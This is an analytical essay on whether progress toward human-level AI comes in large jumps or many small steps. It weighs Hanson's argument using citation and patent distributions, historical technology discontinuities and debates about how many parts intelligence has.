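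The studies of many fields provide some indirect evidence about computing. Besides the result for cybernetics, Radicchi and Castellano found that the citation curve for software engineering had much the same shape as the one for genetics. Waltman and colleagues list the ten most and ten least skewed fields, and no branch of computer science is among them. So computing research was probably about as lumpy as other research around the turn of the century. But these papers appeared before the boom in deep learning, which uses large neural networks and is behind most recent AI. People who expect breakthroughs usually have the period of that boom in mind.

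Running the test on the newest papers would make the results more current but less reliable. When Waltman and colleagues counted citations over three years instead of ten, the differences between fields grew much larger. Machine learning could therefore look unusual simply because the papers tested had been out too briefly to collect many citations.

How concentrated citations appear also depends on which papers are counted. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) found that in the collected works of leading scientists, the top 1% of articles got 30% of the citations on average, with a Gini coefficient of 0.81. These figures describe individual careers, so comparing them with the curve for a field and year would be misleading. A sample limited to prestigious conferences could make citations look more evenly spread than they are, because it leaves out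 the many papers that hardly anyone cites.

Even a clear result in Hanson's favor would only show that machine learning is as lumpy as other research. Issa Rice's wiki includes the question of why AI progress would have to be lumpier than usual for one system to leap ahead. Ordinary lumpiness isn't enough to change the arrival date much if it resembles the citation curve and many steps remain. The test is useful only if citations measure the size of advances.

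### From citations to the size of an advance

Nobody can check this directly because, as Traag points out, research quality can't be observed. Expert opinion doesn't settle it either. *Conference Paper Choices Under Fire* reports that the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014 found little correlation between reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers and the citations those papers later received. Either the reviewers couldn't foresee which papers would matter, or citations reflect something other than what the reviewers were judging.

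Hanson raised the most serious objection in an addition to his 2018 post. A paper's citations might depend only on its rank among the advances in its field. Suppose the best paper in any field gets 1,000 citations and the second best gets 700. A field whose best paper was worth a hundred times its second best would then have the same citation curve as a field in which the two were nearly equal. Hanson thought this unlikely, and wanted clear evidence that the lumpiness of advances varies greatly between fields before he would believe it.

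The objection should be taken seriously because a paper normally lists an earlier work only once, however much it owes to that work. If every paper in a field cites 30 works, including the same breakthrough, the breakthrough gets a thirtieth of all citations even if it made the whole field possible. Comparing only works from the same year loosens this limit, since a paper may cite just one or two of them, but a huge advance can still look only moderately large.

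Some fields depart from the common curve, and these exceptions are the best reply to the idea that only rank matters. If that idea were right, fields would differ only by chance, but Waltman and colleagues found that fields with unusually many top papers in 1994 tended to have unusually many in 1999 as well. They suggest that some fields may really have a few very influential papers and many minor ones, while others are more balanced.

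This reply only partly helps Hanson. The more alike the curves are, the better they support his view that all fields are about equally lumpy, but the more likely it is that citations would produce such curves however lumpy progress was. He allowed for this in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that lumpiness might vary by field "in some more fundamental sense" even though citations don't show it. If so, machine learning's citations could be distributed like other fields' even if its progress were unusually lumpy. An extreme concentration of citations would therefore be a reason to think AI is different, but an ordinary distribution would be only weak evidence that it isn't.

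Citation counts also reflect popularity. Fortunato and colleagues explain that a paper's chance of getting another citation grows with the number it already has, and that well-known authors get a head start. By itself, this strengthens Hanson's case, because if popularity inflates the top 1% of papers' share of citations to 12%, their real contribution is smaller than that.

*Universality of citation distributions* (Golosovsky, 2021) offers evidence that the similar curves in different fields don't come from this snowball effect, which might produce them whatever the size of each field's advances. It compares 40,195 physics papers, 6,313 mathematics papers and 3,043 economics papers, all from 1984. Its model separates citations by authors who found a paper for themselves from citations by authors who picked it up from someone else's reference list. The snowballing differed between the three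 fields, but the papers' initial appeal to readers, estimated mainly from their first two or three years of citations, had nearly the same distribution in all three. The rescaled citation curves matched in 1990 and drifted apart later. So the common shape seems to come from initial differences in the papers' appeal, which isn't necessarily a measure of the size of an advance.

Language models may strengthen the snowball effect. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns* (2024) asked language models to suggest the references for recent papers from four AI conferences, with the original references hidden. The models favored highly cited work even more than the human authors did. If researchers let such models choose their references, citations in machine learning could become more concentrated without any change in the research.

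A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested that the common curve may just reflect how academics cite, since they produce the overwhelming majority of citations. Golosovsky agrees that referencing practices are very similar across disciplines. But the curves for developmental biology and aerospace engineering matched even though the average paper in developmental biology got almost seven times as many citations, so the shape doesn't depend on how heavily a field cites. A better check would use innovations outside academia, and Hanson suggested looking at the value and citations of patents.

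Commenters also raised the problem of secrecy. Companies and armed forces have good reasons to hide their most important advances, and citations can't measure unpublished work. Hanson replied that people who called recent progress in machine learning rapid or lumpy were pointing to published results, so those results were enough for the test. That was a fair answer in 2018, but it is weaker for later systems. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), for instance, withheld the model's size, architecture and training method. Secrecy doesn't clearly favor either side, though, because a company could be hiding one large discovery or thousands of small engineering improvements.

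Finally, the most successful ideas can stop attracting citations because everyone knows them. Economists use the Nash equilibrium without citing John Nash's papers. Traag calls this "obliteration by incorporation". It makes the largest advances look smaller than they were, which counts against Hanson's argument. But an idea usually takes years to become common knowledge, so the problem should be small for a test on recent papers.

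### Giants and ordinary scientists

Sociologists of science argued about a similar question decades before Hanson. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owes much of its progress to mediocre people. The idea that great discoveries depend on many minor contributions became known as the Ortega hypothesis. The opposing view, that progress depends on a few outstanding scientists, is called the Newton hypothesis, after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

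In a 1972 paper in *Science*, Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis by checking whose work physicists cited. They found that physicists drew mostly on the work of a small number of colleagues, and tentatively concluded that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff ran a much broader test in 2010, using papers from 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited papers should draw on moderately cited work as much as other papers do. They concluded that the evidence favored Newton, because in every area highly cited papers cited earlier highly cited work more often than moderately cited papers did.

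Both tests use citations to measure contributions, so they share the weaknesses of Hanson's. If fame attracts citations, famous scientists will seem more essential than they were. Fashion could also explain part of the 2010 result, because papers on a popular topic tend both to cite highly cited work and to receive many citations. But citations are certainly spread very unequally among scientists. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that about 10% of the scientists at a leading university account for about 65% of its citations, while half of the university's scientists account for only 3%.

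Even if the Newton hypothesis is true, Hanson's first premise can still hold for the purpose of predicting dates. Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers a year and only the best 10% contribute anything. That still leaves 1,000 contributions a year, and about a hundred equal steps in total are enough to make an arrival date fairly predictable. One discovery could make AI arrive surprisingly early only if it were worth many years of the field's normal output. The most-cited papers in the 14 fields that Radicchi and colleagues studied fell far short of that. Each got less than 5% of all citations to papers published in its field in the same year, though citations would probably understate such a discovery.

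## What patents, industries and past technologies show

Hanson suggested two measures of innovation outside academia, the value of patents and their citations, but they support opposite conclusions. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated that the power-law exponent for the upper tail was between 3 and 5 for patent citations, but only about 0.7 for the money that patents earned. With an exponent that far below 1, a handful of patents can be worth more than all the others together.

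Whether the innovation literature supports Hanson's first premise depends on what "value" means. Some economists measure what innovations earn, and others measure how much they cut costs or improve a technology's performance. The evidence on costs and performance fits his premise much better than the evidence on earnings.

### What patents and start-ups earn

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared eight sets of data on the rewards from innovation. For the largest set of patents, they used surveys and interviews about 772 German inventions whose owners had applied for a patent in 1977 and paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep it in force until 1995. The other sets cover American inventions patented in Germany, university licences, venture-capital investments, newly listed technology companies and new drugs.

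| Data set | Cases | Share of value held by top 10% | Power-law exponent of upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licences at six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
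| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Drugs introduced in the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| Drugs introduced in 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The top 10% of German patents held 88% of the value, twice the 44% of citations that the top 10% of papers get on the common citation curve. A lognormal distribution with a variance of about 6 matches that share, compared with 1.3 for citations, and would give the top 1% of patents about 55% of the value. The sample leaves out patents that lapsed before 1995. Most of those were presumably worth little, so including them would probably have made the concentration look greater.

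Ariel Pakes (1986) got lower figures by inferring the value of patents from owners' decisions to keep paying renewal fees. According to *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements*, he found that the top 10% of patents held 69% of total value in France, 56% in the UK and 47% in Germany. But a renewal only shows that a patent was worth more than the fee, so estimates for the most valuable patents depend heavily on the distribution the economist assumes. Owners who are asked directly, on the other hand, may misjudge what their patents earned.

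Economists also disagree about the shape of the upper tail. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but the data of Scherer and colleagues usually bend downward, and a lognormal fits most of them best. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions look lognormal overall, but argue that the tails are fatter than a lognormal's. For most of their data they used the Hill estimator, which estimates the power-law exponent from only the cases above a cutoff. The result can change with the cutoff, so they used the data to choose it.

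A downward bend in the graph doesn't rule out an underlying power law. Scherer and colleagues drew simulated patent values from a power law with an exponent of 0.5, then let each patent raise or lower the value of its neighbors. The resulting graph bent much like the graphs of real patent values. Patents often affect each other's value, so the lognormal shape might partly reflect those interactions.

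Even a lognormal distribution would be a problem for Hanson's argument if advances in AI varied as much in size as the German patents did in value. By the earlier formula for unequal steps, with a variance of 6 it would take about 40,000 steps to make the arrival date as predictable as 100 equal steps would. Investors face the same problem. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded that the total return varies substantially even for a large portfolio of projects. They advised governments to judge technology programs by their few big successes and to accept many failures.

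### Why earnings exaggerate the size of advances

An innovation's earnings depend on how much it improves the technology, but also on the size of its market, the strength of its competitors and luck. If two drugs were equally hard to discover, the one for a common disease may earn a hundred times as much as the one for a rare disease.

The newly listed companies show that returns can become more unequal after a product works. Companies seldom list their shares before they have at least one technically feasible product. Scherer and colleagues tracked 53 companies that survived to the end of 1995, including Microsoft, and fitted a power law to their values each year. The exponent fell from 0.96 at the end of 1987 to 0.47 at the end of 1995, which means the values became far more unequal. An investment of $1,000 in Adobe grew to $77,565, while many other companies in the original sample went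 bankrupt or lost their listings.

Share prices moved roughly as a random walk, in which a company's value is multiplied each month by a partly random factor. Many such multiplications produce a lognormal distribution even if every company starts out equal. Some companies no doubt also developed better technology in those years, but the market can turn modest differences between products into enormous differences in returns.

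Luck in research and development alone doesn't explain the inequality. In 16 American corporations that the economist Edwin Mansfield studied, a project had on average a 57% chance of meeting its technical goals. If it did, it had a 65% chance of reaching the market, and then a 74% chance of earning an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues simulated firms whose chances varied around these averages but whose potential profits were all equal. The top 10% earned only 24% of the profits, much less than in any of the real data. More detailed simulations suggested that the opportunities themselves differ greatly in size, though a large commercial opportunity need not involve a large technical advance.

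Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, tried to measure technical importance separately from money by comparing the texts of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. A patent scored highly if its text differed from patents of the previous five years but resembled patents of the next ten. To check the measure, they compiled a list of about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents on the new measure and above 54% by citations. The measure still missed some famous inventions, such as pasteurization.

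Patents with higher scores had only very slightly higher estimated market values. Among patents in the same class that the same firm received in the same year, those at the 90th percentile of the score were worth less than half a percent more than those at the median. Kelly and colleagues estimated market values from stock prices when the patents were granted, so investors may not yet have known which ones would matter. Kelly and colleagues also point out that a minor technical advance can earn a lot if the patent keeps competitors out.

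Their data show when breakthroughs happened, but not what share of progress came from them, because they define a breakthrough as any patent in the top 10% on their measure. Relative to population, breakthroughs were most common in the 1870s, from 1920 to 1935, and after 1985. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with 0.5% to 2% higher annual productivity growth over the next ten years. Because breakthroughs bunch together, the arrival date of human-level AI is harder to predict than a count of innovations suggests.

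### Improvements that follow a breakthrough

Studies of costs give Hanson's premise more support. Around 1960, the economist John Enos studied the processes that refineries used to break heavy oil into gasoline. He compared the savings from introducing a new process with the savings from improving it afterwards, and found that the improvements saved more.

Samuel Hollander reached a similar conclusion in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), a study of DuPont's rayon plants. He classified technical changes as major or minor by how difficult they would have seemed to experts beforehand. At most of the plants, minor changes accounted for more than half of the savings from new technology.

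In *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) used employment records from private businesses between 1983 and 2013 to infer the sources of US economic growth. They reasoned that many jobs should move at once when one firm's innovation displaces another firm's product, whereas a firm that improves its own product should grow more gradually. Very large gains and losses of jobs were too rare for displacement to be the main source of growth. They concluded that most growth came from established firms, more from improving their own products than from taking over competitors' products. However, they didn't measure the innovations themselves, and an improvement to a firm's own product can be large.

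Credit is also hard to divide between a breakthrough and the improvements it makes possible. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $70, and later improvements cut it to $30. The improvements account for $40 of the $70 saved, or 57%. But if the old process had no room left for improvement, none of the $70 would have been saved without the new one. Hollander himself thought minor changes would eventually run out unless a major change opened up new ones.

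The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes two kinds of invention in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Macroinventions are radical new ideas without clear precedent, and microinventions are small steps that improve or adapt existing techniques. He thinks microinventions are far more common and account for most gains in productivity, but run into diminishing returns without macroinventions. This fits Hanson's view that a big idea needs many complementary small ones. It also means that small steps can account for most of the measured gains while the timing still depends on a rare discovery.

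The effect on the arrival date depends on whether the small steps come before or after the big one. Suppose human-level AI requires a discovery with an average wait of 100 years, followed by 100 small improvements that arrive at an average of one a year. The total wait averages 200 years, with a standard deviation of about 100 years, about the same as for four steps averaging 50 years each. Arrival within 20 years is practically impossible because the improvements alone take about a century. The chance of arrival within 100 years is about 4%, compared with 39% if human-level AI required only a single discovery with an average wait of 200 years.

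If the supporting work is already complete, the discovery brings human-level AI at once, and the chance of this happening is about 1% a year. Complementary innovations therefore make an early surprise less likely only if many of them can't be made until after the breakthrough. Even then, a larger research workforce could produce these later improvements much faster than one a year.

### How often past technologies jumped

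In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson recalled a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. He said it wasn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total. AI Impacts had been looking for technologies that broke this pattern. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

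Katja Grace and her colleagues measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later. Those 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, so the jump was 95 years ahead of the trend. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years ahead, and robust if, in their judgment, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

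Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust, and only ten events produced all of these large robust jumps. On average, such jumps made up 14% of the progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. The remaining progress included smaller jumps and some of doubtful size, so not all of it was smooth.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate survey of 50 technologies, 12 of which its author judged to have had a big discontinuity. The author supposed that a third of those would also count as large and robust, which would make the proportion 8%, compared with 32% in AI Impacts' sample.

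Measuring jumps in years of progress at the old pace is useful for forecasting arrival dates, because a 100-year jump in AI would shorten the wait by a century. On average, each trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years, a fifth of the 1-in-200 annual chance that worried Hanson. Many of those jumps would also have been too small to cover two centuries of progress. But the average includes long stretches of ancient history with little data, and most of the jumps the group found happened after 1800, so the modern rate could be considerably higher.

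The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic produced one of these jumps (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Passenger liners had gradually become faster over about 80 years. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. On AI Impacts' measure of how fast a military payload could cross the ocean, this was a jump of 351 years.

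Planes had been getting faster for 16 years by the time they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop, so all that improvement entered the transatlantic speed record at once. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Someone could have seen the jump coming by following the range and speed of planes, but not by following only the records for crossing the Atlantic.

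Nuclear weapons are a better case for people who expect a major discovery to transform AI. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. In 1945 the figure rose to about 4,500 times, which would have taken some 7,000 years at the earlier rate of progress. A recent discovery in basic physics had given engineers access to a far more concentrated source of energy, and the US government spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop it. Someone carefully following conventional explosives would have had no warning. Even so, Grace's group found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

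Famous discoveries often had less abrupt effects. Penicillin did not put the decline in US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its earlier trend, partly because treatment had already been improving quickly. The group's two AI trends, in chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of that size either, but two trends are too few to show that AI is typical.

The 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six product trends that came closest to measuring overall performance had a large jump. A single feature can improve suddenly when designers sacrifice other qualities for it. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and its cargo holds were never full. The first transatlantic telegraph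 cable was much faster than a ship for a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Human-level AI requires competence at roughly every task, so progress toward it should resemble progress in overall performance more than progress in a single feature. That favors Hanson's view, though the comparison rests on only six trends.

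The same data give less support to his assumption about pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of a new class of materials in 1986 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If AI progress sped up by the same factor, a remaining wait of 200 years would shrink to about 14. Grace cautions that she checked this pattern only quickly, but it suggests that a jump's main effect may be the faster progress that follows it.

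### When many contributions add up

Overall performance may jump less often because it depends on many contributions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make this argument for AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their safety plans assume that general AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps unless the inputs to AI research do.

The argument starts from the billions of dollars and thousands of researchers now devoted to improving AI. When a field attracts this much effort, researchers divide the work into many subproblems and try the easiest ideas first. Some subproblems are complements, meaning that success requires solving all of them. Suppose a job has ten stages that take an hour each, and someone finds a way to do one of them instantly. The job still takes nine hours because the other stages are a bottleneck, so even a perfect solution to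 one subproblem cuts the total time by only 10%.

Other subproblems are substitutes, so progress on one can make up for slow progress on another, and total progress is the sum of progress on each. If 100 equally variable lines of research are independent, the relative spread of their combined progress is a tenth of a single line's. Shah and colleagues assume only partial independence, which weakens the effect. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of lines, the combined spread is about 46% of a single line's, and adding more lines barely reduces it.

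The table of returns gives some indirect support for this smoothing. Values are most concentrated for single patents and least concentrated for drugs, which Scherer and colleagues suggest may be because several patents often protect one drug. The top 10% of drugs account for only a slightly larger share of value than the top 10% of papers do of citations. But Scherer and colleagues warn that they may have understated the concentration for drugs by assuming that every drug had the same profit margin.

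Progress that depends on many parts can still jump if one of them is a bottleneck. If nine of the ten stages already take no time, speeding up the last one speeds up the whole job by the same factor. Range was a bottleneck of this kind for transatlantic flight. If dependence on many parts explains smooth progress, trends in basic physical measures should also jump more often, since they presumably depend on fewer parts. But Grace notes that the eight such trends in her sample weren't especially jumpy.

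Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' search for jumps as their historical evidence, so their paper is more an explanation of the pattern than an independent test of it. They also make an exception for a large paradigm shift, which could create a new set of subproblems and change the rate of progress. People who expect a breakthrough in AI usually mean a shift like this.

Shah and colleagues still think that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They plan for AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider this compatible with smooth progress because they measure smoothness against computing power, research effort and data rather than time. If AI systems did much of the research, capabilities could rise very quickly from year to year while keeping their usual relation to those inputs. Shah's group and Hanson largely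 agree that big jumps are rare, but they disagree by more than a century about how soon such AI could plausibly arrive.

The innovation literature therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that a technology's overall performance usually improves through many modest advances, often after a breakthrough has made them possible. It doesn't support the broader claim that small innovations earn most of the money. The pattern of modest advances makes a sudden leap across most of the remaining distance to human-level AI unlikely, provided that human-level AI depends on many separate parts and no single missing part is holding back the rest.

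## Whether intelligence has many parts or few

The record of past technologies is a good guide to AI only if intelligence, like the overall performance of a ship or a locomotive, depends on many separate parts. Hanson thinks it does. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that intelligence could be simple if it had 10 pieces, but not if it had 100,000, and that with only 10 pieces each would have to be big. Someone who expects 10 big pieces can accept that AI researchers have found only small ones so far and say they haven't yet looked in the right place. Decades of modest advances in AI can't settle the question alone, so both sides turn to evidence about minds.

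### Hanson's toolbox

In *Irreducible Detail* (2014), Hanson starts with subjects in which he thinks a simple general theory can't solve most problems. No single method breaks every code, because there are too many possible codes and too many kinds of weakness, so codebreakers have to learn a lot about particular codes. Ecologists can explain in general terms why species suit their surroundings, but to predict details of a particular forest, they need to know many of its other details.

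Hanson adds intelligence to this list. He argues that human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, each handling a limited range of jobs, and use many of them for each task. He thinks ordinary software gets smart in the same way. The architecture that organizes the modules matters too, but usually much less than having more and better modules.

He applied this idea to AI two years later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). He argued that the more modules a system has, the less improving one of them raises its overall performance. This was his main reason for doubting that a few more innovations would produce human-level AI. He compared intelligence to the world economy, in which Google's advances in software gave it a big lead in its own industry but were small relative to the whole economy.

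In the 2019 interview he extended the argument to tools of all kinds. He said that in schools, companies and whole nations, most of the value of what people know lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. Suppose a toolkit has one general tool worth 100 and 1,000 specific tools worth 1 each. Doubling the value of the general tool adds more than doubling the value of any other tool, but it raises the total by only 9%.

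This example assumes that the general tool adds only its own value. If the general tool is a lathe that makes the other 1,000 tools, a better lathe might improve all of them. Hanson also sees a power law in the value of tools, and if its exponent is low enough, a few tools could account for most of the value.

His list of subjects has a similar weakness. A commenter on the 2014 post pointed out that it mixes two kinds of difficulty. Thermodynamics sets a fixed limit on prediction, whereas markets stay unpredictable because traders react to every new method of predicting them. Codes are hard to break partly because codemakers respond to new attacks in the same way. Nobody changes the physical world to defeat a machine that has learned to see, so the examples of markets and codes apply to intelligence only in part. The forest example may even support the view that intelligence has few parts,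 because variation, inheritance and selection are a simple process that produced the detail ecologists can't predict, although it took billions of years.

### A simple learner that builds the parts

In the 2016 discussion, Open Philanthropy's staff, who had talked to AI researchers, saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as significant as the recent ones in deep learning, would solve most or all of the remaining problems. They thought a few insights would more plausibly produce an AI that could quickly learn to be good at many things than make AI good at those things directly. The finished system might be very complicated, but its complexity would come from a small set of learning algorithms.

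The number of parts in intelligence can mean the number in a finished mind or the number that people have to invent, and the arrival date of human-level AI depends on the second. Children who grow up in Cairo and Tokyo learn different languages, each with thousands of words and irregularities, without any engineer or gene supplying those details in advance. Much of Hanson's evidence concerns how many abilities a capable mind has. That evidence supports a long wait only if learning can't supply most of those abilities.

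In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued for an especially strong version of the simple-learner view. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. The same brain design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, even though evolution never selected people for building rockets. Byrnes adds that the design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome.

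He believes that today's leading AI systems use the wrong kind of algorithm and will never reach human level, however much computing power and engineering their makers add. He expects somebody to find a different algorithm, closer to the brain's. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, it will need no more than about 30 person-years of further work to go far beyond human ability, and that a single gaming graphics chip may be enough to train it. If he is right, people who follow the leading systems will get very little warning.

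One objection to the idea that intelligence has a simple core is that somebody should have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture published in 1859 that nobody has proved, even though a proof would now win a million-dollar prize. The delay doesn't show that the proof must be long, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took great effort to find. This is a fair defense of a simple core, but it gives no reason to expect anyone to find it soon.

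The genome gives Byrnes less support than it seems to. Its roughly three billion letters would fit in 750 megabytes, which is 7,500 bytes, or a few pages of text, for each of Hanson's 100,000 pieces. Even if only a hundredth of the genome describes the brain, each piece would get about a sentence. The genome's size rules out a brain with billions of separately specified parts, but Hanson never proposed that many.

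The uniformity of the cortex is better evidence for a simple learner. But the brain also has structures with quite different designs, such as the cerebellum and the hippocampus, and neuroscientists don't know how much of human intelligence would survive without them. According to Byrnes himself, there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program with the cortex's abilities. Until somebody does, his claim that the algorithm is simple remains a conjecture.

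### What separates people from chimpanzees

Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

Hanson told AI Impacts that a human who grew up without culture wouldn't be much more capable than a chimpanzee. He thinks people pulled ahead because they could accumulate knowledge by copying one another. To copy a skill, you have to watch closely, map another person's movements onto your own body and control your hands precisely. Speech also requires fine control of the mouth. Chimpanzees have some of each ability, so modest improvements could have been enough. He said his view of intelligence could change if he saw evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, or examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

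In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) takes the similarity to mean that a chimpanzee's mind is most of the way to a human one. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, and then only about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach the human level. He also argues that evolution is slow and can't plan ahead, so a step it managed by trial and error shouldn't be very hard for engineers.

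His figures also limit how many genetic improvements could have spread one after another since the two species split. A gene that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate people from chimpanzees. If the number is 300,000, there was time for about 340 such genes to spread in sequence. Many more could have spread side by side, so the total number of changes could still be large. But the gap can't have required thousands of such improvements if each had to wait for the last to spread.

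This is good evidence that the final stretch was short for evolution. It doesn't show how far AI is from the start of that stretch, and Hanson doubted in 2019 that researchers could match even an insect's ability to handle many small, messy problems in a complicated environment. Engineers also don't have to follow evolution's order. Chess programs beat the world champion without having a mouse's ability to find food. Yudkowsky allows for this, writing that if the last stretch turned out to be long for AI, he would conclude that people had found a way to match *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like its mind. AI has developed in a very different order from animals, so the short stretch between chimpanzees and people is weak evidence of how much work remains.

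### What language models replaced

For decades, researchers built separate programs to translate documents, summarize them, answer questions about them and judge whether a review was favorable. A large language model, a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, now does all of these jobs and writes software. Engineers trained one network on an enormous amount of text and then trained it further to make it more useful, without building a module for each job.

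This is a serious problem for the 2014 version of Hanson's argument, at least if programmers have to supply the modules. Rohin Shah had drawn a similar lesson by 2019. In a remark that Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah says that when a network can learn a task end to end, from raw input to final output, it does better than a system with a hand-built structure. He thought this had happened in vision and language and was starting to happen in robotics. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems of the day had a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need a lot more. He thought people who inferred otherwise were making the beginner's mistake of underestimating how hard it is to build large software systems without much structure.

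Language models fit Open Philanthropy's distinction better than they fit either extreme. Their designers specified a fairly compact learning method, and training produced most of the detail. But that detail came from text containing what millions of people found out, mostly a little at a time, so Hanson can still say that competence consists of many small things.

Hanson's own account of human evolution, in which people owe most of their advantage over chimpanzees to accumulated culture, poses a problem for his argument. If he is right, a machine that can learn from written culture may gain much of that advantage without anyone having to invent 100,000 parts. Most of the text it would learn from already exists, which could make human-level AI arrive sooner. The gain may be limited, though, because people don't write down everything they can do. Byrnes also expects systems that imitate human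 text to run into the limits of existing human knowledge.

The wide range of jobs that one model does is also not evidence of large innovations. Hanson treats the two as separate matters in his comments on Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes dividing AI into many services. He compares the question of whether one system should do many tasks to the old question of whether a firm should make something itself or buy it. Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract with a supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Likewise, one AI system would do many tasks if splitting them among separate systems wasted a lot of effort.

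One of Drexler's critics predicted lumps of this kind, because many services would need similar abilities and it would be cheaper to combine them. This has proved largely right for language, since translating a contract and summarizing it both require understanding it. But a product can take over many tasks without any large discovery. The smartphone replaced the camera, the road map, the alarm clock and the music player, and it depended on years of gradual improvement in chips, screens and batteries. Finding out how lumpy the innovations behind language models were requires measuring what each method contributed.

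### Parts in sequence and in parallel

Even if both sides agreed on the number of parts, they could still disagree by centuries about when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself rapidly once it starts, but he lists the date when it will start among the things people probably can't know.

Suppose human-level AI requires 100 parts, and each takes a random time to invent, with an average of 20 years and the same chance of success every year. If researchers can begin each part only after finishing the one before, the total is 2,000 years on average, as in the earlier model of equal steps. If 100 teams start on all the parts at once, AI arrives when the slowest team finishes. With 100 teams at work, the first success comes after 20/100 of a year on average. With 99 still working, the next comes after another 20/99, and so on until the last team, which needs another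 20 years on average:

average wait = 20 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 104 years

| Number of parts (20 years each on average) | Average wait, one after another | Average wait, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 200 years | 59 years |
| 100 | 2,000 years | 104 years |
| 1,000 | 20,000 years | 150 years |
| 10,000 | 200,000 years | 196 years |

Ten times as many parts take ten times as long if they come one after another, but add only about 46 years if teams work on them all at once and the number is already large. The difficulty of each part can matter far more than the number of parts. Five parts that average 200 years each would take about 457 years in parallel, so a mind with 100 fairly easy parts could arrive centuries before a mind with five hard ones. Someone who believes intelligence has a simple core still has to explain why that core should be easy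 to find.

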